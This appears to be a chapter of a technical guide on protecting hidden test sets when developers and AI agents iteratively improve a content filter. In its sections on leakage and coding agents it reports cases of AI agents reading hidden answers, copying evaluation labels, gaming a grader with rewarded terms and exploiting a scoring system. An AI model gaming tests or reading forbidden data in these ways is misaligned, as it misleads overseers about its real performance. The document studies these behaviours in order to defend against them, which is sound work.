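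The filter's 800 proposal requests should contain most of the common faults. A fault that affects one request in 100 will appear about eight times, but one that affects one in 500 will be missing about 20% of the time, so the team will sometimes need more examples.

Readable data also helps explain why one-bit replies were enough for the research agents that Bertran and colleagues studied. On the classification tasks, the agents had between 20,000 and 1.28 million examples to train on. They could look for errors there and use the gate only to choose between strategies. A filter proposer with no readable failures would have to guess what to change, and 20 yes-or-no replies would test only 20 guesses.

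Detailed feedback sometimes accounts for only a small part of the improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) compared ways of revising skills for robots and other embodied agents, testing the skills on 45 hidden layouts. Skills revised from the previous version with feedback from readable layouts succeeded on 10.2 more layouts per round than skills rewritten from scratch. Without that feedback, but with the proposer's own practice runs, revised skills succeeded on 8.7 more, so the feedback added only 1.5 layouts.

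### What to do after a rejection

The team should first consider whether the rejected edit needs repair. Most edits rejected under the filter's 2-point rule may be harmless but useless, and some are good edits that failed by chance.

The proposer can then run the candidate and the baseline on the proposal set and read every request that the baseline got right and the candidate got wrong. The overall improvement measured on this set will usually be too high, but the team can get a fairer comparison by leaving 200 of the 800 proposal examples unread until a rejection. It can then read those 200 without opening any gate examples.

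If the proposal set doesn't reveal the fault, the team should collect more examples. To reduce labelling, it can run both versions on new, unlabelled requests and label only those on which they disagree. The filter has two decisions, so every disagreement is either a fix or a break. If the versions disagree on 11% of requests, 1,000 new ones will produce about 110 to label. The evaluator should check that none of the new requests duplicates a gate or report request.

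The team can also write examples to test a suspected fault. If a candidate relaxed the rule about "kill", developers could write requests about killing processes, weeds, bacteria and people. These examples help find mistakes, but they can't show how often the mistakes occur in real traffic.

OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* shows how to turn failures into tests that developers can rerun. It runs a financial-analysis agent on a fictional company, collects human and AI comments on the traces, and converts those comments into tests. The comments also guide the proposed changes, so these tests belong in a proposal set and can't serve as an independent gate.

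If new examples don't help, the proposer can ask the evaluator for a hint. The evaluator chooses from a fixed list, for example:

- The candidate blocks more harmless requests.
- It allows more harmful requests.
- It does both.
- Neither group got clearly worse.

A message chosen from four options carries at most 2 bits, so the team should count it as two accept-or-reject queries. Adding three such messages to 20 accept-or-reject replies would widen the worst-case margin from 13.2 points to 14.7.

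A hint is most useful for deciding which proposal failures to read. In an early experiment by Rong He, six revisions were made after a message that named a weak category but showed no failures. They repaired 11.5% of the failures in that category and 22.0% of the failures in other categories. Six revisions are too few to show that the message did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

The last option is to move some gate examples into the proposal set and replace them.

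### Why the failed examples can't move alone

Moving only the failures, which are the examples developers want to read, makes the gate easier and can reverse its decisions. Suppose the rejected candidate fixed 23 requests and broke 32, which gives it 421 passes against the baseline's 430. The table shows the expected result if the evaluator replaces different groups of examples with new requests and reruns both versions.

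| Examples replaced | Baseline passes | Candidate passes | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 421 | −1.8 points |
| The candidate's 79 failures | 466 | 488 | about +4 points |
| The baseline's 70 failures | 490 | 457 | about −7 points |
| 79 chosen at random | 430 | 421 | −1.8 points |

In the second row, the rejected candidate would pass comfortably unchanged, because the evaluator has removed every request the candidate failed but kept the 23 that only the baseline failed. In the third row, the gate unfairly favors the baseline for the same reason. Rerunning both versions doesn't correct either result, because the remaining examples are no longer a fair sample.

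The evaluator should therefore choose examples without looking at their results. If it moves 50 at random, the proposer can expect about eight of the candidate's 79 failures, including about three requests that the change broke. The other 42 or so will have passed, but removing them too keeps the gate fair.

### Replacing 50 examples a month

A team can also replace gate examples on a schedule, so it doesn't have to decide after each rejection whether to open part of the gate. For the filter, the evaluator labels 50 new requests each month, adds them to the gate, and moves 50 of the existing 500, chosen at random, to the proposal set. Any large group of related requests has to move together. The evaluator then creates a new manifest and reruns the baseline.

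Suppose the baseline passed 43 of the 50 outgoing requests and passes 41 of the new ones. Its score falls from 430 to 428. A candidate that passes 438 has a lift of 2.0 points, so the evaluator accepts it under the 2-point rule. If the evaluator had compared it with last month's 430, the lift would have been 1.6 points and the candidate would have been rejected.

Replacing 50 requests changes the baseline's score by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, even if the traffic stays the same. The change in its score therefore isn't evidence that the filter got worse. To compare candidates from different months, the evaluator should run them all on the current gate.

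The schedule requires 600 newly labelled requests a year. It adds about seven baseline failures a month to the proposal set and keeps the gate up to date with changes in traffic. Because requests are retired at random, some stay in the gate much longer than others. About 28% of the original gate remains after a year and 8% after two, so the team may also want to retire any request older than a set age.

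Replacing a tenth of the gate examples each month removes overfitting only slowly. If luck made the released version look 2.9 points too good, the expected excess falls to about 2.6 points after one month and about 1.4 after seven. The team shouldn't restart its query budget every month, because 450 of the 500 examples are the same.

The new requests also provide a small independent check on the released version. With only 50 requests, the measured lift over the previous version has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the evaluator should combine several months of requests before drawing a conclusion.

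Replacing examples also reveals a little about the new ones. Once the proposer has the outgoing requests, it can work out that the baseline passed 41 of the 50 new ones. Revealing that count for a group of 50 is reasonable.

### Disclosing a severe failure

If a gate run shows that the released filter allows a request for help with poisoning someone, the evaluator should immediately send the request and the filter's decision to the people who can fix it, because protecting users matters more than keeping the gate example hidden. If only an unreleased candidate has the fault, no user is exposed to it, so the evaluator can reject the candidate without revealing the request.

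The team should define "severe" before testing starts, and the evaluator should decide whether a failure qualifies. Otherwise, a proposer could use the exception to see ordinary failures.

After the disclosure, the evaluator moves the request and any close variants to the proposal set. The evaluator waits until the next monthly batch to replace them, because replacing one request immediately could reveal the result on its replacement. Until then, both the candidate and the baseline run on the smaller gate. The evaluator records the date, the affected version, the reason, the retired examples and everyone who saw them.

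Developers should test the repair on both the disclosed request and new variations of it. The evaluator should also add unseen requests of the same kind to a separate hidden safety check, so that the mix of requests in the main gate stays the same.

Each disclosure removes an example because the released version failed it, which slightly favors that version in later comparisons. Removing one request out of 500 shifts the lift by at most about 0.2 points, which is acceptable when it helps fix a dangerous fault. Removing ten could shift it by about 2 points, the filter's whole acceptance margin, so the team should replace the entire gate well before disclosing ten.

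## Other ways hidden examples reach developers and AI agents

The limits on what the gate's replies reveal hold only if the proposer has no other information about the gate examples. For example, if the proposer can read a log that lists which of the 500 requests failed, the 13.2-point margin for 20 accept-or-reject replies no longer applies.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) works out the same condition for a related problem. L3M is Amazon software for running AI agents. In one example, an agent that can read private source code sends questions to a second agent that can search the web. If the first agent's messages have a fixed total length of k bytes, the second can reveal at most 8k bits about the code, however much it sends out. This limit holds only if the messages are the sole link between the agents. Eisenach and colleagues warn that a designer also has to count or rule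 out the timing and number of messages and any shared files, and that L3M's permissions don't do this by themselves.

### Channels and checks

| Channel | How it can leak gate examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared folders | The gate file is somewhere the proposer can open | Log in with the proposer's permissions and try to open it |
| Logs | The test program records each request and its result | Search the proposer's logs after a gate run |
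| Caches | Saved answers or measurements come from gate requests | List every file that a gate run creates |
| Error messages | A crash report quotes the request | Submit a candidate that crashes on purpose and read the reply |
| Run times | A candidate runs longer on certain requests | Confirm that fast and slow candidates get replies at the same fixed hour |
| Graders | An explanation quotes the request or its label | Read a sample reply and remove everything except the agreed fields |
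| Public copies | A customer has posted the request online | Search for distinctive phrases before adding a request to the gate |
| Staff with two roles | Someone labels gate requests and also writes changes | Compare the list of people who have read the gate with the list of proposers |

The evaluator can test several of these at once by adding a dummy request that contains a made-up word, running the gate, and searching for that word everywhere the proposer can look. The dummy request doesn't count towards the score.

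The candidate can also leak hidden examples, because it reads every gate request during the test. With network access, it could send the requests elsewhere, and with permission to write files, it could save them for a later version. *MELD* (2026) describes a system of AI research agents that runs image and language candidates without network access and keeps the private evaluators outside the agents' workspace. The system also restores the protected scoring files before each test, so a candidate's changes to them can't carry over to the next test.

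A candidate's behavior can also reveal information about the hidden examples. Suppose the candidate pauses for a second on every request that mentions passwords. A proposer who sees the run time can estimate how many such requests the gate contains. If the time can take any of 900 values, it carries up to 9.8 bits, slightly more than an exact count. Crashes can carry the same information if the reply includes the number of completed requests, so the evaluator should leave that number out when it rejects a candidate.

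If the filter calls another company's model, each gate run sends all 500 requests to that company. Developers who share the evaluator's account there may be able to read the requests in its logs, so the evaluator needs a separate account.

AI agents may open hidden files if they have access to them. In *RSI-Opt* (2026), agents improve the instructions and tools that other agents use to train models. One first-generation agent read the description of a held-out task before the researchers restricted its file access. An audit found no other direct reads, but later generations build on earlier ones, so information from that read could have spread without another agent opening the file.

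Grading code needs the same protection if it contains test cases. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compared signal-processing programs written by AI with and without access to the evaluator's code. On average, access raised scores by 0.093 on the original test but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. One of the three methods gained 0.066 on the new signals, while the other two scored 0.020 lower. The code explained the task and also revealed the fixed test cases, which may be why one method still benefited. The filter team can give its proposer a written scoring policy and keep the test cases in a separate file.

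### When a person carries the information

Meiklejohn describes how a developer can overfit a hidden set without copying any of it. Suppose a test shows that a song recognizer often confuses "So Ready" with "Arrow". The developer studies both songs, adds a feature that measures rhythm, changes a threshold and runs the same test again. The test labels determined which feature the developer added, even though they never entered training. Excluding unusually short tracks because they lower the score has a similar effect, and so does stopping when the score looks good enough.

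On the filter team, the evaluator might casually tell a developer that most gate failures are medical questions. That remark is part of the transcript, even though it never went through the testing program. The same applies to a chart shown in a meeting or a complaint about a particular request. The evaluator should record such disclosures and count them against the query budget.

Having the same person label gate requests and edit the filter is riskier, because they can't reliably ignore what they have read. The simplest rule is that nobody who has read the gate data proposes changes while that data is in use. The rule also needs to cover AI agents, including those that summarize test results for other agents.

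Deleting the result, starting a new branch of the code or asking another agent to rerun the test doesn't undo the result's influence. But Meiklejohn limits the restriction to systems that inherit choices based on the result. A recording that helped tune the song recognizer can still be a fair test for unrelated work on crowd noise. His rebuilt project keeps a permanent record of which version each sealed evaluation tested, so a later reader can check whether the result influenced the next version.

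Files computed from hidden examples need the same treatment as the examples. If a team chooses a threshold using gate results, the threshold still carries information about the gate after someone deletes the requests. Meiklejohn removed 1,120 derived files after two failures in his project. One failure involved leakage and the other was a faulty measurement, but the surviving records don't show how many files belonged to each.

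### Impossible test cases in PROCTOR

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi describes a leak that occurred while he was running automated prompt improvement on contract analysis, compliance review and code-quality scoring. In early tests, the agents could open files in their workspace, and some found saved results that contained the expected answers. They copied those answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. After Wahi removed the saved results and the agents' file tools, the pass rate was 68.1%, or 32 cases. On five other test suites, runs with the leak also scored 100%, while runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

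The clean scores may slightly understate what the agents could do. Without file tools, some agents kept trying to open files until they ran out of time, and Wahi had to rewrite the prompt to fix four such cases.

A badly written test case exposed the cheating. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis of the contract would produce that answer, but the compromised runs passed. Wahi now plants such cases and calls them canaries. A perfect score on a suite with a canary triggers an investigation before anyone accepts the result.

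PROCTOR, the system that Wahi built in response, divides the work among four AI components:

- The Orchestrator runs tests, manages files and applies approved changes. It is the only component with tools.
- The Critic reads failures on the training cases and diagnoses them, but may not write prompt text.
- The Optimizer drafts a change from the diagnosis, but can't test or apply it.
- The Teacher reviews the wording of the change. Mechanical checks, such as a limit on the number of edits, override its approval.

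The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher see only training cases. The Orchestrator splits each suite once and freezes the split, but it creates no holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases, so most of Wahi's ten suites have none. Where a holdout exists, the Orchestrator extracts only its pass rate and uses it as a warning, not a gate. It keeps an approved change if the training pass rate doesn't fall.

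The Teacher also looks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case. The filter's evaluator could search candidates for gate text in the same way, and a match would be a strong sign of a leak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that hidden cases can enter a prompt almost word for word, and that this is easier to find because prompts are readable, but readability doesn't prevent it.

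Wahi logged 13 automated rejections or reversals in about 50 iterations.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Change added too many examples | 2 |
| Change replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The total needs some caution. Wahi says elsewhere that the automated gate accepted the placeholder change and that only a human audit caught it. The two rejections for too many examples happened partly because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the mechanical check allowed only one. The six changes that lowered the pass rate are more informative, because the Teacher had approved all of them.

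Separating the roles took very little compute. In one run on 100 cases, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

This field report comes from one author and covers one family of models and mostly small suites. Each pass rate comes from a single run, and nobody else can rerun the internal systems. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but it isn't evidence of how often they would happen elsewhere or how much PROCTOR improves a finished agent.

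When a filter has only two possible answers, a single canary is weak evidence of cheating, because an honest filter could match its wrong label by mistake. The evaluator could instead add five obviously harmless requests labelled "not allowed". If an honest filter had a 2% chance of blocking each one and its mistakes were independent, it would block all five about three times in a billion. Because the canaries' labels are wrong, the evaluator should exclude them from the score and remove them before the old gate joins the proposal set. A cheating candidate could still avoid detection by deliberately allowing the canaries.

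Hiding examples also doesn't protect against a flawed grader. In one of Wahi's runs, the optimizer learned to fill explanations with terms the grader rewarded, and their pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without any improvement in finding defects. *EvoSkill v2* (2026), which describes a system that writes skills for AI agents, reports that an earlier version found and exploited a defect in a spreadsheet benchmark's grader. The current version keeps validation and test attempts off the improving agent's machine, but the user still has to check the grader before the run.

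### Coding agents with labels in their workspace

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, tested what coding agents do when they can read the evaluation labels and a user keeps asking for a higher score. The researchers built 34 machine learning tasks (10 tabular, 12 text and 12 image) from existing datasets, mostly Kaggle contests. The agent could read the training data and a "public" evaluation file with its labels, but not a private evaluation set. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked the agent to improve it.

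Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, giving 1,326 runs. The agent used the public labels as a shortcut in 403 runs (30%). (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results give 403.) This happened on every task and with 12 of the 13 agents. In nearly all the affected rounds, the agent copied the labels into its answers or trained on them.

The agents that did better on the private sets also tended to exploit the labels more often. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A team that switches to a stronger AI proposer therefore shouldn't expect it to avoid exploiting labels it can access.

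An AI judge decided which runs counted as exploitation. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 197 of 214 rounds, and 15 of its 17 errors were missed cases, so the true number of affected runs could be higher.

Chen and colleagues also varied the instructions in a smaller experiment, in which four agents each attempted three tasks once per setting. Under the default instructions, all 12 runs exploited the labels. A reminder to treat the labels as held-out test data reduced this to nine runs, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one. Some of the behavior may therefore have come from unclear instructions. More demanding messages from the user moved the first exploit from round 20 to round 4 on average, although openly hostile messages had a weaker effect.

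The explicit ban is easy to add and worth including, but it failed one time in 12, which is too often for it to be the only protection. In one run with the milder reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels, then copied them directly into its answers. It scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.01 on the private one. Removing the labels from the workspace prevents this whether or not the agent follows instructions.

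An agent may also look for information outside its workspace. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the attack became part of the agents' research into exploiting an automated scoring system.

### Who should hold the hidden examples

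The simplest arrangement is a separate process on a machine that the proposer can't access. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), which tests agents that write control programs, keeps 16 validation cases and 32 held-out cases per environment on a server. The agent never learns which cases they are, its scores on them or any details of its failures. After the agent finishes, the server uses the validation cases to choose a version of its program, then scores that version on the held-out cases. This works well against an AI proposer with restricted permissions, but developers who administer the server can still open the files.

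Giving the data to a separate team prevents much of the leakage through people. For the filter, the team could be one person in customer support who understands the policy and doesn't write changes. The developers also need to lose access to the storage, backups and test logs. The evaluator still works for the same company and may feel pressure to approve a release, so their pay or deadline shouldn't depend on the candidate passing.

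An outside body is more independent, but usually takes longer and can't always test the company's own kind of traffic. ARC Prize, an outside body that runs AI benchmarks and contests, provides different levels of access to its tasks. Its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark of colored-grid puzzles has 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the semi-private tasks have passed through commercial model providers' systems and could have leaked, while the private tasks are kept for final scoring. ARC Prize reports record scores only on these two hidden sets. Contest programs run on them without internet access, on four specified graphics processors, for at most 12 hours, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026).

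One system scored 76.11% on the public evaluation tasks, which its developers had used to tune it, and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) interprets the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. The gap is consistent with that, but with 120 tasks in each set, its standard deviation is about 5.6 points, so moderate overfitting could easily go unnoticed.

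The newer *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) benchmark uses interactive games. Its public set mainly demonstrates the format and deliberately leaves out some of what the hidden games test, which makes tuning on the public games less useful. The filter team shouldn't copy this design, because its proposal set has to resemble the hidden sets. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) used 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and treats its near-perfect results as evidence about those games only, since the newest models may have seen them in training.

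Two US government agencies have also addressed this problem. NIST (2026), the national standards institute, announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests submitted models on data that developers can't see. Data providers contribute a dataset and a task, and NIST plans to publish the models' scores with their uncertainty. The program started with three tests and results from one model, so it isn't yet practical for most teams. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, includes a section on test data reuse in its nonbinding 2022 guidance for software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images.

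For the filter, it makes sense for someone outside the development team to run the gate as a separate process, which the team may need to query 20 times. An outside body suits the report set better, because the team needs only one result from it and customers have more reason to trust a figure the company didn't produce itself.

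## Opening the report set once and stating the result

The filter's candidate beat the baseline by 3.0 points on the gate. That figure is probably too high even if nothing leaked, because the team would not have it if the candidate had failed. Suppose a candidate is truly 2.0 points better than the baseline. Its measured lift on 500 requests has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the 2-point rule accepts it about half the time. Its measured lift averages 3.1 points when it passes and about 0.8 when it fails. This inflation affects even a single candidate, and choosing the best of several adds to it.

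The team therefore needs a measurement that it did not use to make the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares corrections for this problem in randomized experiments and sorts them into five families. The simplest is to choose the winner on one part of the data and measure it on the other, as the team does with its report set. The other four adjust the winner's score by calculation, which is hard to do here because a developer or AI agent may have written each candidate after reading the previous reply.

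*SPLICE* chooses prompts by their validation accuracy but takes its published figures from untouched test examples. At the search sizes in the paper, its worst-case bound allows a gap of more than 24 points between a prompt's validation score and its true accuracy, which is wider than any lead the paper reports. The paper describes the bound as correct but uninformative at that scale.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also found a separate test useful, in this case for AI graders of clinical notes. In two of three search campaigns, the winning prompt gained five to seven points on 20 consultations, but the gain disappeared on 47 held-out ones. The first campaign had already saved its winning prompt for use, and that prompt later had a false-alarm rate of 21.9% on new data. The third campaign saved a prompt only if it beat the baseline on the held-out consultations, and none did.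 With 47 consultations, though, the test could also miss a real gain of five points.

### From the written plan to the published figure

1. The team writes a plan that names the candidate, the baseline, the main measure, any requests to exclude, the number of runs and the statistical analysis. It also specifies how to count crashes.
2. The evaluator checks the candidate, baseline, grader and report file against the hashes it recorded earlier.
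3. It runs both versions on all 700 requests and saves every output.
4. The team publishes the result of the planned analysis, whatever it is.
5. The evaluator records the date and marks the set as used.

A rehearsal on proposal requests before step 3 will expose most crashes and grader bugs at no cost to the report set.

The clinical-notes project measured its baselines on the held-out set before the search began, so the final comparison needed only one run of the candidate. That works for a filter that always gives the same answer to the same input. If a provider might have changed the underlying model in the meantime, the evaluator should run the baselines and the candidate together at the end.

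The plan allows the team to explore the results afterwards, but the team should label anything it finds that way as exploratory. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with two sets of tests, one of which accepted more wrong programs. Zhang marks each claim as either confirmatory, meaning planned before the data existed, or exploratory, and publishes the checks on the measuring instruments however they turn out.

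### The filter's result

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 572 | 30 |
| Baseline fails | 44 | 54 |

The candidate fixes 44 of the 700 report requests and breaks 30, so the lift is 14 out of 700, or 2.0 points. Its standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{74-14^2/700}}{700} \approx 0.0123,$$

which gives a 95% interval of −0.4 to 4.4 points. A careful team could publish this sentence:

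> The new filter made the right decision on 88.0% of 700 requests that we had not used in development, and the old one did so on 86.0%. The difference is 2.0 percentage points (95% interval −0.4 to 4.4), so we cannot rule out that the two are equally accurate.

The lift is one point lower than at the gate, a gap too small to show whether the team overfitted the gate. The difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so even unbiased measurements of the same true lift would differ by a point or more about 60% of the time. The acceptance rule alone could also explain the gap, and if the report requests are newer, a change in traffic could contribute.

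The result also does not show that the candidate is no better. If its true lift is 2.0 points, a set of 700 requests will produce an interval entirely above zero only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 2,100 requests.

If the team pooled the gate and report sets, the interval would exclude zero, but the inflated gate results would still bias the lift upward. The pooled total would be 79 fixes and 50 breaks in 1,200 requests, a lift of 2.4 points with an interval of 0.6 to 4.3.

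A better way to get a useful statement from a small set is to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter. Zhang planned to accept a gap of up to 1.5 points between the two training methods. The measured gap was 0.20 points, with an upper limit of 0.75, so Zhang could report that any harm from the weaker tests was small, at least in short training runs on small models. If the filter team's plan had included the claim "at most 1 point worse", this result would support it. The claim would be much less convincing if the team chose the 1-point limit after seeing the interval.

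The team can still release the candidate, because the gate accepted it and the report result shows no sign of a serious loss, but the team can't advertise a proven improvement.

### An 80-task test that ran once

Lee's August 2026 study of agents that answer business questions is a good example of the one-run rule, although its test set had been contaminated earlier. Before the run, Lee fixed the measures, comparisons and file hashes, and committed to writing "outperforms" only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Lee then ran each of six systems once on the 80 test tasks.

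Lee's agent used a 7-billion-parameter model and handled 53.7% of the tasks correctly. A 32-billion-parameter model without the agent's rules and checks handled 30.0% correctly. The difference was 23.7 points, with an interval of 11.2 to 37.5, so the plan allowed the word "outperforms".

The cost comparison was less clear. The agent's cost per correct answer was 6.5% lower than that of a 7-billion-parameter model given worked examples in its prompt, but the interval included zero. On the validation tasks, the agent had been 155% more expensive. Lee left the discrepancy between the two results unresolved and claims no cost advantage over that baseline.

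Lee also followed the rule when it meant losing one of the study's planned contributions. The agent had a routing feature that declined a question or passed it to a larger model when confidence was low. The feature raised the score from 72.5% to 73.8% on validation but lowered it from 56.2% to 53.7% on test. These are differences of one task and two tasks, so neither is good evidence about the feature. Lee thought the confidence threshold made the agent too cautious, but checking a better one would have required a second test, so the negative result stands.

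Lee had used the validation tasks seven times during development, and the agent scored 20.0 points lower on test than on validation. Running the baselines on the test set helped explain the fall. The directly prompted 32-billion-parameter model scored 17.5 points lower on test too, which suggests that the agent's fall was mostly due to harder test tasks. The agent's lead over that model fell only from 26.3 points to 23.7. Without this comparison, the agent's lower score would have looked like severe overfitting.

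The plan's one weakness was that its interval treated the 80 tasks as independent, although they came from only ten families of templates. When Lee resampled whole families instead, the interval widened to −12.5 to 56.2 points. Lee kept the planned interval as the main result and published the wider one beside it. That was the right way to handle a flaw discovered late, although the wider interval deserves more weight. Ten families are too few for either interval to be reliable.

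### When the evaluator may run the set again

| What happened | Is another run allowed? | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's machine stopped after 400 requests | Yes, for the remaining 300, with the same files | The interruption, and whether anyone saw partial results |
| The candidate crashed on some requests | No, they count as failures | The number of crashes |
| The evaluator tested the wrong file | Yes, with the file named in the plan | Both results and the cause |
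| The grader had a bug | No, but the evaluator can rescore the saved outputs | The figures before and after the correction |
| The result was disappointing | No | The result |
| The team has a second release | Preferably on a new set | Every earlier use, if the team reuses the old set |

After an interruption, the evaluator should keep the 400 finished results. If the system's answers vary between runs, starting again would give the team two sets of results to choose from.

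A grader bug needs more care, because correcting it can change the conclusion. Suppose the grader marked "allowed." as wrong because of the full stop. After the correction, the candidate has 46 fixes and 29 breaks, so its lift rises to 2.4 points and the interval starts just above zero. The correction is legitimate, but readers will reasonably wonder whether the team would have looked for the bug if the first result had been better. Publishing the results from before and after the correction lets readers judge for themselves. The evaluator also has to rescore both versions on all 700 requests, not just the ones the candidate failed.

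Lee's study shows how to make this kind of correction checkable. Lee lists six defects found in the scoring program during the project and identifies the two that changed a reported measure of the agents' behavior. The raw outputs are public, so anyone can repeat the scoring without rerunning the models.

A similar problem arises if the team looks for wrong labels only among the candidate's failures, because every correction will then raise the candidate's score. The filter has only two possible decisions, so a wrong label can affect the lift only where the two versions disagree. A reviewer can therefore relabel just those 74 requests, without knowing which version made which decision.

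After a disappointing result, the team can return to development, but it needs a new report set for the next attempt. It isn't fair to keep adding requests to the old set until the interval excludes zero. If the team tests at 700 requests and tests again at 1,400 whenever the first result isn't significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 8%. A second set of 700 is more useful as a separate measurement published beside the first.

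For a second release, the old report set can become the next gate, provided the proposer has seen only its totals. It is larger than the current gate, and the released version's score on it isn't inflated, because the team didn't use it to choose that version. If new requests aren't available, the team can reuse the old report set for the published figure, but it should say so and restate the earlier result.

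Keeping the results on individual examples private preserves this option. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can write software documentation to an expert standard. It publishes 175 development items with their scoring rubrics. For another 117 items, it keeps the rubrics, reference answers and individual scores private and reports only totals.

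Each of the seven agents attempted every item once. The top two scored 47.3 and 46.2 out of 100, a gap that could easily be luck, since the 95% interval for each agent's patch quality was more than 10 points wide. If developers start using these totals to improve their agents, the 117 items will become gate data.

### Publishing only the best result

Testing several versions privately and publishing only the best score defeats the one-run rule. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies were allowed to do this on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

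The researchers then submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was noise. A company that could hide the lower score would have moved above those four models without improving its own. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, but part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

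This experiment is better evidence than the paper's simulation, for which Singh and colleagues give conflicting results. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

The site's operators disputed the paper in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They called one of its claims unsupported by evidence and defended the site's integrity and transparency. They also said the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. That answers a complaint about how often models appear, but not the concern about hidden scores. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

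Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, the leaderboard lists only generally available models, and the operators keep a public log of changes to their method. Readers still need to know how many versions a company tried before choosing the one listed. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every submitted result permanently and limiting private tests, for example to three models at a time.

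### What to tell the reader

The filter team can publish the following record with its result.

| Item | Filter team's entry |
|---|---|
| Set sizes | 800 proposal, 500 gate, 700 report |
| Gate queries | 7, of which 1 was accepted |
| Gate replies | Accept or reject, with totals after an acceptance |
| Who held the data | Gate: a colleague outside the development team; report: an outside body |
| Times the report set was opened | 1 |
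| Earlier exposure to hidden requests | None known |
| Exclusions and changes to the plan | None |
| Gate result | +3.0 points, used to choose the candidate |
| Report result | +2.0 points (95% interval −0.4 to 4.4) |

The number of queries and the reply format help readers judge how inflated the gate score might be. For the published figure, what matters most is how many times the team opened the report set. If the team opened it three times, readers need all three results, because they can't tell from the final score whether the team stopped when it got a number it liked.

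In a statement about prior exposure, "none known" is a weaker claim than "none" and usually the accurate one. A team that knows of exposure should describe what leaked and which requests the leak affected. Lee did this for the contaminated phrases and asks readers to treat the 80-task result as a single frozen evaluation with prior exposure, not as a clean test.
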